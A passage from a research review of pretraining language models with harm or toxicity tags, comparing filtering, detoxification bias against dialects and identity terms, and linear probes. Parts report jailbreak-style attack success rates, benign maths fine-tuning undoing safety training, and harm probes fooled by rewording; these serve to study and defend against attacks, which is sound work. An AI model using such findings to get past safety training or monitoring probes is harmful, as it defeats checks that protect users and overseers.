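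The comparison with filtering favors tagging. The filter removed only the most toxic 4% of samples, while the non-toxic tag was applied only to the cleanest 35%, so the tagged model was prompted for much cleaner text than the filter left in the training data. When Prabhumoye and colleagues lowered the filter's threshold to 0.4 and then 0.35, its reduction in toxicity rose from 18.5% to 30.8% and 36.8% in their smallest setting, compared with 59.3% for INST. They didn't test a threshold of 0.1, which would have matched the tag, because they would have struggled to find enough non-toxic text to replace what they removed.

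The narrower tag also raises the earlier limit on how much conditioning can amplify a blind spot. If the tag covers the cleanest 35% of samples, conditioning on it can make harmful text that Perspective scores below 0.1 up to 2.9 times as common in unprompted output, compared with 1.05 times in the million-sentence example. The published scores can't show whether this happened, because Perspective would score that text low too.

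The larger model kept more of its toxicity reduction when fewer samples were tagged. In one variant, the team put the non-toxic tag on 3.8% of all samples instead of 31%. With the larger training set, the toxicity reduction dropped from 59.7% to 27.4% in the 357-million-parameter model, but only from 63.5% to 51.4% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This fits the earlier prediction that a larger model won't necessarily learn more than its labeller's rule, and may instead learn that rule from fewer examples.

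The form of the number also mattered. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced MEDA's two fixed numbers with Perspective's actual scores to two decimal places, toxicity probability fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed numbers. Their detailed results give 49.8% for what appears to be the same fixed-number model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. Exact scores may have worked less well because they spread the same examples over dozens of numbers, leaving the model fewer examples of each.

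*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores sped up pretraining, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. The study measured general performance and did not test steering. A detailed score can help a model predict the text that follows without giving users a convenient way to steer it.

#### Why human ratings seemed unnecessary

Prabhumoye and colleagues reported only Perspective's scores because an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.97 between those scores and human ratings. That correlation was measured on text with a wide range of scores. Tagging deliberately narrows that range, so the correlation may not justify leaving out human raters.

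To see why this matters, suppose that human ratings rise in a straight line with Perspective's score, with the same amount of scatter at every level. A correlation of 0.97 then means that the score accounts for 94% of the variation in the ratings. If tagging shrinks the spread of scores to a tenth of what it was, the scatter stays the same size and the correlation falls to about 0.37:

(0.1 × 0.97) / √(1 − 0.97² + 0.1² × 0.97²) ≈ 0.37

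The real fall might be smaller or larger. Text that a model writes under a tag could also contain a higher proportion of toxicity that Perspective misses than the text in the earlier study, which would weaken the correlation further. The next section covers human ratings of strongly detoxified models, which test this directly.

One of the team's published examples shows what the score can leave out. The opening text is scornful of a woman's "facts" and breaks off as it begins to report one of her claims about African-Americans. The ordinary model completes it with a claim that they are lazy. Under INST's non-toxic tag, she instead claims that those in Philadelphia have been treated as equals over voting rights. The ordinary model's version repeats a racist insult, but the scornful opening distances the writer from it, much as in the news report about the councillor. The tagged version contains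 no insult but could play down real discrimination. Readers could disagree about which is worse, but a scorer that relies on offensive wording would favour the tagged version.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective has biases against marginalised groups, which could affect their models, and note that developers could use another classifier. They also tested whether the models could recognise offensive text, using four tasks from a separate dataset with 32 worked examples in each prompt. The 8.3-billion-parameter INST model scored 61.7 and the ordinary model 54.7, where guessing would score 50. So tagging didn't damage recognition, though filtering did almost as well, at 61.0. The smaller models mostly scored close to guessing. None of these tests included the tag, so they can't show what the models learned the tag to mean.

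### A separate judge for safety pretraining

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. They took the requests from four standard collections and, for models without chat training, rewrote them as text for the model to continue. They judged the outputs with the HarmBench classifier, a language model that decides whether an output matches a description of a harmful behaviour. They did not use this classifier to label the pretraining data.

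| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After chat and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The last row has received the most attention. The maths problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them undid nearly all of the ordinary model's safety training. The model with safety pretraining and SafeBeam kept much more of its protection.

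Attack success after the maths training fell by about 16 percentage points before SafeBeam was used, and by another 15 when SafeBeam began using the tag's probability. The team measured the first drop by adding its changes to the data one at a time. Keeping only pages with a harm score of 0 raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages lowered it to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 23.0% (the accompanying text gives 20.0% for this last step).

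It isn't clear whether the last model in that series had also trained on tags. Its 23.0% matches the figure for the full safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam. If these are two different models, tags made no difference until SafeBeam used them. If they are the same model, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the rewritten data.

SafeBeam's 15 points may not all be due to the tag either. SafeBeam replaces ordinary generation with a beam search, which tends to produce more predictable text. The judge's instructions exclude vague or very short instances of harmful behaviour, so output that became duller or less complete could count as safe. Comparing SafeBeam with a beam search that discards candidates at random would isolate the effect of the tag's probability, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

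The first row is better evidence about pretraining than the last. During chat training, which came before the maths training, Maini and colleagues added some tagged examples from another safety dataset so that the model wouldn't forget what the tag meant, so the later results partly reflect those examples' labels. Straight after pretraining, the model had learned the tag only from the pretraining labels, and SafeBeam still cut attack success from 28.8% to 11.6%.

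The team also tried introducing the tag only during chat training, after ordinary pretraining. After the maths problems, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model with tagged pretraining. This suggests that early tags last better, but the 8% model had also seen rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons throughout pretraining, so the timing of the tag can't explain the whole gap. The 30% figure is about 9 points below the ordinary model's 38.8%, and is perhaps most useful as a rough estimate of what tags can do without the rewritten data.

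These results are stronger evidence of reduced harm than the 2023 scores because the judge was independent. A model can't do well simply by matching the labelling classifier's mistakes, unless the judge makes the same ones. Maini and colleagues also told the judge, in its template, not to count text that merely discusses or analyses a harmful behaviour, so the report of the councillor's insult should pass.

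However, even a perfect judge could tell little from the requests about whether the model had learned the concept of harm or the classifier's rule. One is for a social media campaign to ridicule overweight people, and another is for a poem praising the Nazi party. Almost any person or harm classifier would flag a compliant answer, so a model would avoid giving one whichever standard it had learned.

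The grader was less independent for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini judged responses to 300 harmless requests that sounded controversial, and it had also supplied the reference scores behind the pretraining labels. This overlap matters less here because the judge only had to recognise refusals. Safety pretraining did not appear to increase refusals on this test, which compared models without SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues, whose study of timing is discussed in a later section, used the same two judges and found that models refused harmless requests slightly more often with SafeBeam.

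### A tag that no harm classifier made

Gao and colleagues tried to make pretraining more efficient by putting the web address of the source site before each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without a tag. Trained on 160 billion tokens, the model matched the average benchmark performance of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

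They then repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test, with 4,096 samples and Detoxify as the grader, but used Wikipedia's address instead of the "good" token. The address lowered toxicity scores in both models, more so in the one trained with addresses. The ordinary model had presumably seen enough mentions of Wikipedia in its training text to connect the name with a certain kind of writing.

Detoxify wasn't used to make these tags, so the model can't have learned Detoxify's quirks from them. It learned what Wikipedia text is like. Wikipedia contains few insults, but also little swearing, banter or personal conversation. A model that writes an encyclopaedia entry about a river instead of a forum post will get a lower toxicity score without having learned anything about harm. Some of the drop in toxicity scores in Korbak and colleagues' experiment could have the same cause, if the "good"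 token moved the model away from forum text in general.

Tags can also affect traits that correlate with the property they mark. With no worked examples in the prompt, Gao and colleagues' model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly. Its score rose to 60.9% when they added the address of a trivia site to the prompt, and fell to 53.6% when they added the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Nobody had labelled the training documents for common sense. A harm tag could similarly affect dialect, subject matter or formality, wherever these correlate with the classifier's labels.

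Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's address with its own random string, and the model's average benchmark performance didn't change. A tag can therefore be useful in training even if it starts with no meaning, as long as it groups similar documents. They tested this only on benchmarks, so we don't know whether a random string for Wikipedia would lower toxicity as much as the real address.

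Developers still use tags of this kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source, none of which rates harm. The model in *Steerable by Design* predicts its hundreds of labels itself as it writes, unless a user sets them. Errors in those predictions could add to the errors in the original labels.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) cites Korbak's tokens as an early success but instead uses a model as a judge during pretraining. The language model writes candidate text and learns from the judge's preferences. This brings back the optimisation pressure that tagging avoids, so an independent grader matters even more here than for a model trained on tags.

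### What the labelling classifier's score can show

The earlier example of a million sentences makes it possible to work out how the labelling classifier would grade different models. In that example, 4% of sentences are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table compares four models, the last three writing under the "good" tag:

| Model | Flagged by the labelling classifier | Harmful |
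|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no tag | 5.1% | 4% |
| Copies the classifier perfectly | 0% | 0.84% |
| Understands harm, knows only how often the classifier errs | 2.7% | 0.84% |
| Writes no harmful text and otherwise writes as before | 2% | 0% |

The perfect copy gets the best possible grade. The model that writes no harmful text gets the next-best grade, because it still writes harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags. The second and third models write harmful text equally often, but one is graded as flawless and the other as about half as toxic as the ordinary model. Grading with the labelling classifier therefore misses some harm and also ranks a model that copied the classifier's errors above one that learned the intended property.

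This is a reason to be suspicious of very low scores. Suppose Korbak and colleagues' model had stopped writing harmful text but otherwise wrote like the ordinary model. It would still have written harmless sentences that Detoxify scores highly. Its average score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the ordinary model, so those sentences could have contributed at most 8% of the ordinary model's average. In the example above, harmless sentences make up 37.5% of everything the classifier flags. If Detoxify's errors are even a quarter as common as in the example, the model must have been avoiding some harmless text too.

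If the model avoided the word "gay", that would be evidence that it had learned the classifier's false positives, but it isn't conclusive. The threshold for "good" was so strict that the tag may have taught the model to avoid anything doubtful. The model could then avoid the word because Detoxify penalises it, or because the model had stopped writing about people and their relationships. The average score is the same in both cases.

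A large fall in the classifier's score shows that the model has learned to use the tag, and Prabhumoye and colleagues' comparison with and without the tag leaves little doubt about that. The fall also shows that the model writes less of the harm the classifier can detect. Conditioning on a tag that covers most text can hardly increase the harm the classifier misses in unprompted output, so total harm has very probably fallen too. The size of that fall is unknown, and a thirteenfold drop in the score could come with a much smaller drop in harm.

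Grading the model with a different classifier helps only if that classifier makes different mistakes from the one that supplied the tags. Perspective would be a poor check on a model trained with Detoxify's tags, because both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data and react strongly to swearing. The HarmBench classifier is a better choice because it judges whether the text carries out a described behaviour, but the test must include outputs on which the labelling classifier and a person would disagree.

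## Do a classifier's biases pass into models trained on its verdicts?

A classifier's biases do pass into models when developers use its verdicts to filter training text or to steer a finished model. The studies of tagged pretraining described so far didn't test for such biases, so the best evidence about tags comes from filtering, which uses the verdicts in a closely related way.

### Why filtering is evidence about tags

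If a model trained on filtered text and a model conditioned on the "good" tag both learned perfectly from the same classifier and threshold, their unprompted output would have the same distribution as the text that passed the filter.

In practice, a tag-conditioned model differs from one trained on filtered data because only the tag-conditioned model was trained on the flagged text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which compares models pretrained on differently filtered text, warns that developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity well and one that seldom generates it. A tag-conditioned model might do both. It can also generate toxic text on request because, as Prabhumoye and colleagues point out, anyone can put the toxic tag in the prompt instead of the non-toxic one.

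Training on the flagged text could also make a model copy the classifier more closely. Suppose a classifier flags every sentence in which people describe themselves as gay. A model trained on the filtered data never sees these sentences, but it may still write them, because it can learn the word and the way people describe themselves from other text. A tag-conditioned model sees thousands of them after a "bad" tag, so it can learn directly to avoid them under "good". Experiments on filtering may therefore understate the risk from tags for simple quirks like this one.

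### Filtering web text with Perspective

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a public collection of web pages. They trained one model on the whole collection and the others on versions without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They then tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, again using Perspective to score the continuations. In the table, toxicity probability is again the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Loss is the average penalty per token when the model predicts existing text, so lower is better.

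| Highest score kept | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

All three thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. They warn that Perspective's lower scores are uncertain, and that Jigsaw focuses on higher scores when it works to reduce the classifier's biases. Prabhumoye and colleagues' non-toxic tag has the same weakness, because its cut-off was 0.1.

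At least three human raters then judged each of 300 continuations per model, deciding whether it added to the toxicity of its opening. Detoxified models rarely write high-scoring text, so the team included extra high-scoring samples and weighted the results to compensate. The average human toxicity rating fell largely in line with the average Perspective score. Filtering had therefore reduced toxicity as people see it, which was assumed but not checked in the studies of tagged pretraining.

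The raters were an imperfect standard, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions were unclear about whether neutral reporting on a sensitive topic, or quoting a toxic remark, should count as toxic, so raters could reasonably have disagreed about the councillor's sentence.

The ratings also test the earlier prediction that a scorer becomes less informative once a model has learned to avoid high scores. The rank correlation between Perspective and the raters was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.38 with the mildest filter and about 0.3 with the two stricter ones. It was 0.17 when the team also used a second classifier to reject toxic outputs from the most filtered model. But the correlation rose to 0.59 under PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation.

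### What the false alarms show

After the strongest interventions, most outputs that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives. For example, a description of a beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for a double bass course scored 0.95. Five of the seven high-scoring outputs in a published list contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, so Perspective may have been reacting to fragments of words.

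Identity terms were also common. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. "Muslim" appeared in 11.7%, compared with 3.9%.

The 30.2% describes only the outputs that Perspective flagged, so it doesn't by itself show that the model inherited a bias. Suppose 41 of every 1,000 flagged outputs from the unfiltered model contain "gay". If filtering leaves those 41 in place and reduces the other 959 to 95, the word's share rises to 30%, although the model uses it no more than before. A model that had fully copied Perspective's scoring of the word would avoid using it in ways that Perspective flags. The false alarms mostly show where Perspective's verdicts differ from people's, and they suggest that the filtered model had not learned all of Perspective's quirks.

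One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Comparing how often the two models use the word in all their outputs would test inheritance more directly, but Welbl and colleagues give that rate only for the unfiltered model (0.7%).

### Harmless text that became harder to predict

Loss provides better evidence that the classifier's bias entered the model. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.90 on text that Perspective scored 0.5 or more and by 0.17 on text scoring below 0.1. The filtered model therefore gave each token, on average, about 2.5 times less probability than the unfiltered model did in the high-scoring text, and about 1.2 times less in the low-scoring text. A filter is meant to have some effect like this, because the model was not trained on documents like the ones removed.

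Filtering also made the model worse at predicting encyclopaedia text, which it isn't meant to do. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for women than for men, and more for the ethnic minorities than for European Americans. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, whose sentences the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering therefore introduced disparities that the original model didn't have.

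Perspective's errors on identity terms probably explain part of this, because they remove harmless pages about the groups those terms name. But correctly removing abusive pages could have a similar effect. Abusive pages about Hispanic people also contain Hispanic names and places, so a model trained without those pages sees fewer examples of both. The measurements can't separate the two causes. The result is undesirable either way, but only in the first case do a classifier's mistakes pass into a model.

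The evidence on dialect is more clearly linked to the classifier. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African-American English tweets (5.53) than on the white-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in each dialect as prompts, then compared Perspective's verdict on the continuations with human ratings of 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect:

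| Model | Perspective, African-American English | Perspective, white-aligned English | Raters, African-American English | Raters, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The Perspective columns give toxicity probability and the rater columns give average toxicity, so the numbers can be compared between dialects but not between Perspective and the raters. Perspective scored both models' output as more toxic after African-American English prompts, whereas the raters found similar levels in both dialects. The raters' averages have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest real difference is possible. A developer who trusted Perspective might respond to the remaining gap by filtering more strictly, which would make the model even worse at predicting African-American English.

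#### Why a small change in loss can hide a large bias

Loss can reveal a bias but can't rule one out. Imagine a program that draws documents from a model and rejects any that its classifier flags, except that a flagged document gets through with probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

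Suppose the classifier flags every document that mentions an actress, and lets only one in 100 million through. The rejection lowers such a document's probability only once, adding at most −ln(10⁻⁸), or about 18.4, to its total loss. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is at most 0.037 per token. The program would almost never produce a document that mentions an actress, yet the increase in loss would be much smaller than the 0.17 that the strictest filter caused on clean text.

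The same calculation applies to a tag at the start of a document. A tag-conditioned model could have almost the same loss on text about each of two groups, yet rarely write about one of them when given the "good" tag. Tests for inherited bias therefore need to count how often the model writes about each group, as well as measure how well it predicts existing text.

### Steering a finished model

Earlier the same year, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had found similar biases by a different route. They started with GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model that had already finished pretraining, and made it less toxic in four ways:

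- They fine-tuned it on comments labelled non-toxic.
- They used PPLM to steer its activations.
- They used GeDi, which adjusts the probability of each next token with the help of a second, smaller language model.
- They generated ten outputs and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

All four methods relied on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

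Xu and colleagues tested dialect by comparing tweets in African-American English with white-aligned equivalents of the same tweets, which is a better control than most studies had. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions, and the ratio approached 400 as they increased GeDi's strength. This strength is an exponent on the classifier's probability. A value of 1 corresponds to ordinary conditioning, and higher values have the same effect as a low β in the optimisation formula given earlier. The steepest increases may therefore be a better guide to optimisation than to conditioning on a two-way tag.

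Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original. They rated the text from every detoxified model as less toxic, but its quality generally fell, and it fell further after African-American English prompts. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject after these prompts. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected raters' judgments of grammar, comprehensibility or consistency, but they didn't compare these ratings by dialect, so the two results are compatible.

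Xu and colleagues blame the skewed toxicity labels described by Dixon et al. and Sap et al. Any method that learns from those labels will tend to avoid African-American English and identity terms. Xu and colleagues predict that conditional language models such as CTRL "will likely exhibit the same type of biases". Their explanation depends on the labels, not on how developers use them, so it should also apply to harm tags.

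Welbl and colleagues' dialect results in effect replicate the earlier findings with a larger model and filtering during pretraining. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the bias is specific to one steering method. However, both used scorers trained on Jigsaw's comments, so they don't show how much bias would come from a labeller not trained on those comments.

### What newer filters remove

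More recent audits have examined the filters but haven't trained models on the filtered data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African-American English. Their counts imply that C4's block list, which removes any page containing a listed word, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had identified as African-American English. The classifier was unreliable, though. Human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked, and many of the others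 were lists of search terms or artists' names.

In the newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared word lists and trained filters with guardrails, which are language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They ran all three kinds of system on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two other guardrails and a list of sexual terms showed the same pattern. The trained filters didn't always share the other systems' biases. For example, the word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while a filter trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 8.1%.

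Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. The team chose many of these sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong on ordinary web text. The results for guardrails still matter for tagging, since developers now often use language models to label pretraining data too.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit. Language models predicted slang from African-American and Latine communities less well than other queer slang, and hate speech detectors rated it more toxic, as we would expect if models inherited the biases of toxicity filters. But for individual terms, how well a model with 1 billion parameters predicted the slang correlated significantly with a quality filter's scores and not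 with a toxicity filter's. Toxicity filters may therefore contribute less to such gaps in ordinary training data than they did in Welbl and colleagues' strict experiments.

Veloso and colleagues also compared models trained on different data mixtures. The models that scored as less biased against queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. A low score on a stereotype test therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a group's own language.

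### The PaLM 2 conjecture

PaLM 2 would be an especially useful case, because Google pretrained it with toxicity tags and released it commercially. Dutta and colleagues suggested that it had inherited a fault from Perspective. For 12,700 toxic statements that PaLM 2 had written, they compared Perspective's scores with the safety feedback that came with the model's responses. The feedback rated each response from "negligible" to "high" in six categories, including toxicity and violence.

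The two sets of ratings were correlated. Dutta and colleagues had also found that the feedback often gave low or medium ratings to calls for violence against minorities. Because Google had used Perspective scores in training PaLM 2, they conjectured that the poor calibration "possibly stems" from Perspective, but said this needed deeper investigation.

The conjecture's basic weakness is that the feedback may not come from the language model. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers using PaLM 2, attributes the ratings to adjustable "safety filters" and mentions Perspective among the products that contribute to safety solutions. If a separate classifier produces the feedback, that classifier's errors don't show what PaLM 2 learned from the tags it was trained on. The correlation might instead arise because the filter and Perspective share training data or components. Google's *Safety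 and content filters*, a guide to the later Gemini models, says their filters block output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. This makes a separate filter plausible for PaLM 2 but doesn't prove it had one.

Even if PaLM 2 produced the ratings itself, a correlation would be weak evidence that it inherited Perspective's biases, because two accurate toxicity detectors would also agree with each other. Researchers would need to show that PaLM 2 repeats Perspective's mistakes more often than a comparable model trained without Perspective's scores. The sample also lacked statements that the feedback rated "high", because Google's system blocks those without returning the text.

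Some of the surprising ratings may also arise because, according to Google's guide, the feedback estimates how likely text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence. A medium rating therefore doesn't necessarily indicate moderate harm, but this distinction can't explain a low rating for an obvious call to kill people.

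### A quality filter that helps for an unexpected reason

A classifier can improve a model without selecting the kind of text its developers intended. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) studied this in quality filtering in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Developers train a classifier to distinguish a small, high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it rates most like the collection. Many developers assume this makes their training data resemble the collection.

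The team trained models of 350 million parameters on data filtered more and more strictly. Accuracy on a set of school science questions generally improved. If the data had also come to resemble the high-quality collection, the models should have become steadily better at predicting that collection, but for most collections they improved at first and then got worse. Under some of the strictest filters, they predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

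The explanation lies in what the classifier's score measures. For an ideal classifier, it is:

score(x) = p_high(x) / (p_high(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_high(x) is how common text x is in the high-quality collection, and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. If recipes make up 10% of both, they score 0.5. If physics explanations make up 1% of the collection but only 0.1% of the web, they score 0.91, even though recipes are ten times as common in the collection. The filter favours text that is unusual on the web and removes text that is typical of it.

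Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one high-quality collection by score. As filtering became stricter, models kept improving on the highest-scoring tenth of the collection but got much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth, which looked most like ordinary web text. As with the harmless sentences about actresses in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the model got worse on good text that the classifier associated with bad text.

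The filter was still useful. In another experiment, the team kept the top 20% of web text under one classifier, which produced a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. They then used that set to train a second classifier and kept its top 1%. A model trained on the 1% answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the high-quality set itself, so removing bad text helped more than matching the high-quality set.

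Most of a harm classifier's benefit could likewise come from removing obvious abuse, which even a crude classifier recognises.

### How strict should the verdict be?

Human ratings make it likely that the "good" tag reduces real toxicity, especially since Welbl and colleagues tested a filter with the same 0.1 cut-off as Prabhumoye and colleagues' tag. The loss measurements and Xu and colleagues' experiments make it likely that the tag also carries over biases about dialect and identity. But part of the damage in the filtered models may come from not training on the text that the filter removed. A tag-conditioned model does train on that text, so it should understand African-American English better than a filtered model, even if it avoids writing it under the "good" tag.

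The trade-off between lower toxicity and higher loss on clean text depends on the filter's threshold. Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter removed 15% of documents and reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic openings from 0.44 to 0.28, while loss on clean text rose by 0.03. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed more than half of the remaining documents and raised loss on clean text by 0.15, but toxicity probability on non-toxic openings fell only from 0.20 to 0.17. It fell more on toxic openings, from 0.56 to 0.41.

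Korbak and colleagues used an even stricter threshold, although Detoxify's scores aren't directly comparable with Perspective's. If tagging works like filtering, a milder threshold would keep much of the reduction in harm and give the model fewer of the classifier's mistakes to learn.

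## What do probes find inside tag-conditioned models?

A model that writes a courteous paragraph about turning away tenants under the acceptable tag may have no concept of polite prejudice, or it may represent the prejudice well but still produce it because the classifier labeled such text acceptable. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with probes, which examine the numbers a model computes as it reads. In the main study to probe models pretrained with tags, harmful and safe text were easiest to separate inside models that had seen tags from the start. But the labels in that test came from nearly the same source as the tags.

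### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and the list is usually a few thousand numbers long. To train a linear probe for harm, researchers run labelled passages through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful passages and low for harmless ones:

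score(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b an offset. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a passage's score depends only on how far it lies along that direction. The model doesn't change. Researchers then score held-out passages and report accuracy or AUC, where an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify a word's part of speech. A probe that memorises a label for each word will do well on new sentences too, because most of the words reappear. To measure this, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising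 the word and remembering its label. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The small network could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the model it was probing. The control also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to access there.

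*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

### A selective probe may still read only words

Random labels don't address a more serious problem with probes for harm, which is that a probe could respond only to swear words. Such a probe would do badly on random labels and well on most toxicity data, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and by that standard the swear-word probe would wrongly count as evidence that they encode harm. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text is more useful.

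Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests. A simple classifier that counts short word sequences was usually above 95%. On harmful requests from two other collections, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so a request for how to make a bomb became one for how to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually worded.

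Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly capture shallow patterns. But the harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in both wording and meaning, so a probe could separate them by wording alone even if the models also represented something deeper.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that both contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. On kinds of prompts excluded from training, the probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in four pretrained models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The activations therefore held information about meaning beyond simple word and character patterns.

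The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on a second collection, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. None of these models is known to have been trained with harm tags, so a probe can mix the concept with surface cues even when no classifier labelled the model's training data.

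The labels used to train a probe also shape what it finds. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 of Jigsaw's comments, then searched the language model's weights for components pointing in the same direction as the probe. Two of the main patterns it found promoted words such as "nude" and "intercourse", which a person looking for hatred would probably not choose. The paper attributes these patterns to the dataset and the model.

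### When should the tags begin?

Sam and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety measures began. The measures came from the safety pretraining project and included rewritten harmful pages, refusals and the scattered warning token. They started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and until then the models trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model, the 100% case, trained on such text throughout, without tags. The team also trained a version with the rewritten pages and refusals but no tags.

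They tested each model after pretraining, after chat and safety training, and after further training on maths problems. They generated text in two ways, by ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, the search that discards candidates likely to lead to the warning token. The table shows which starting points left the models safest:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
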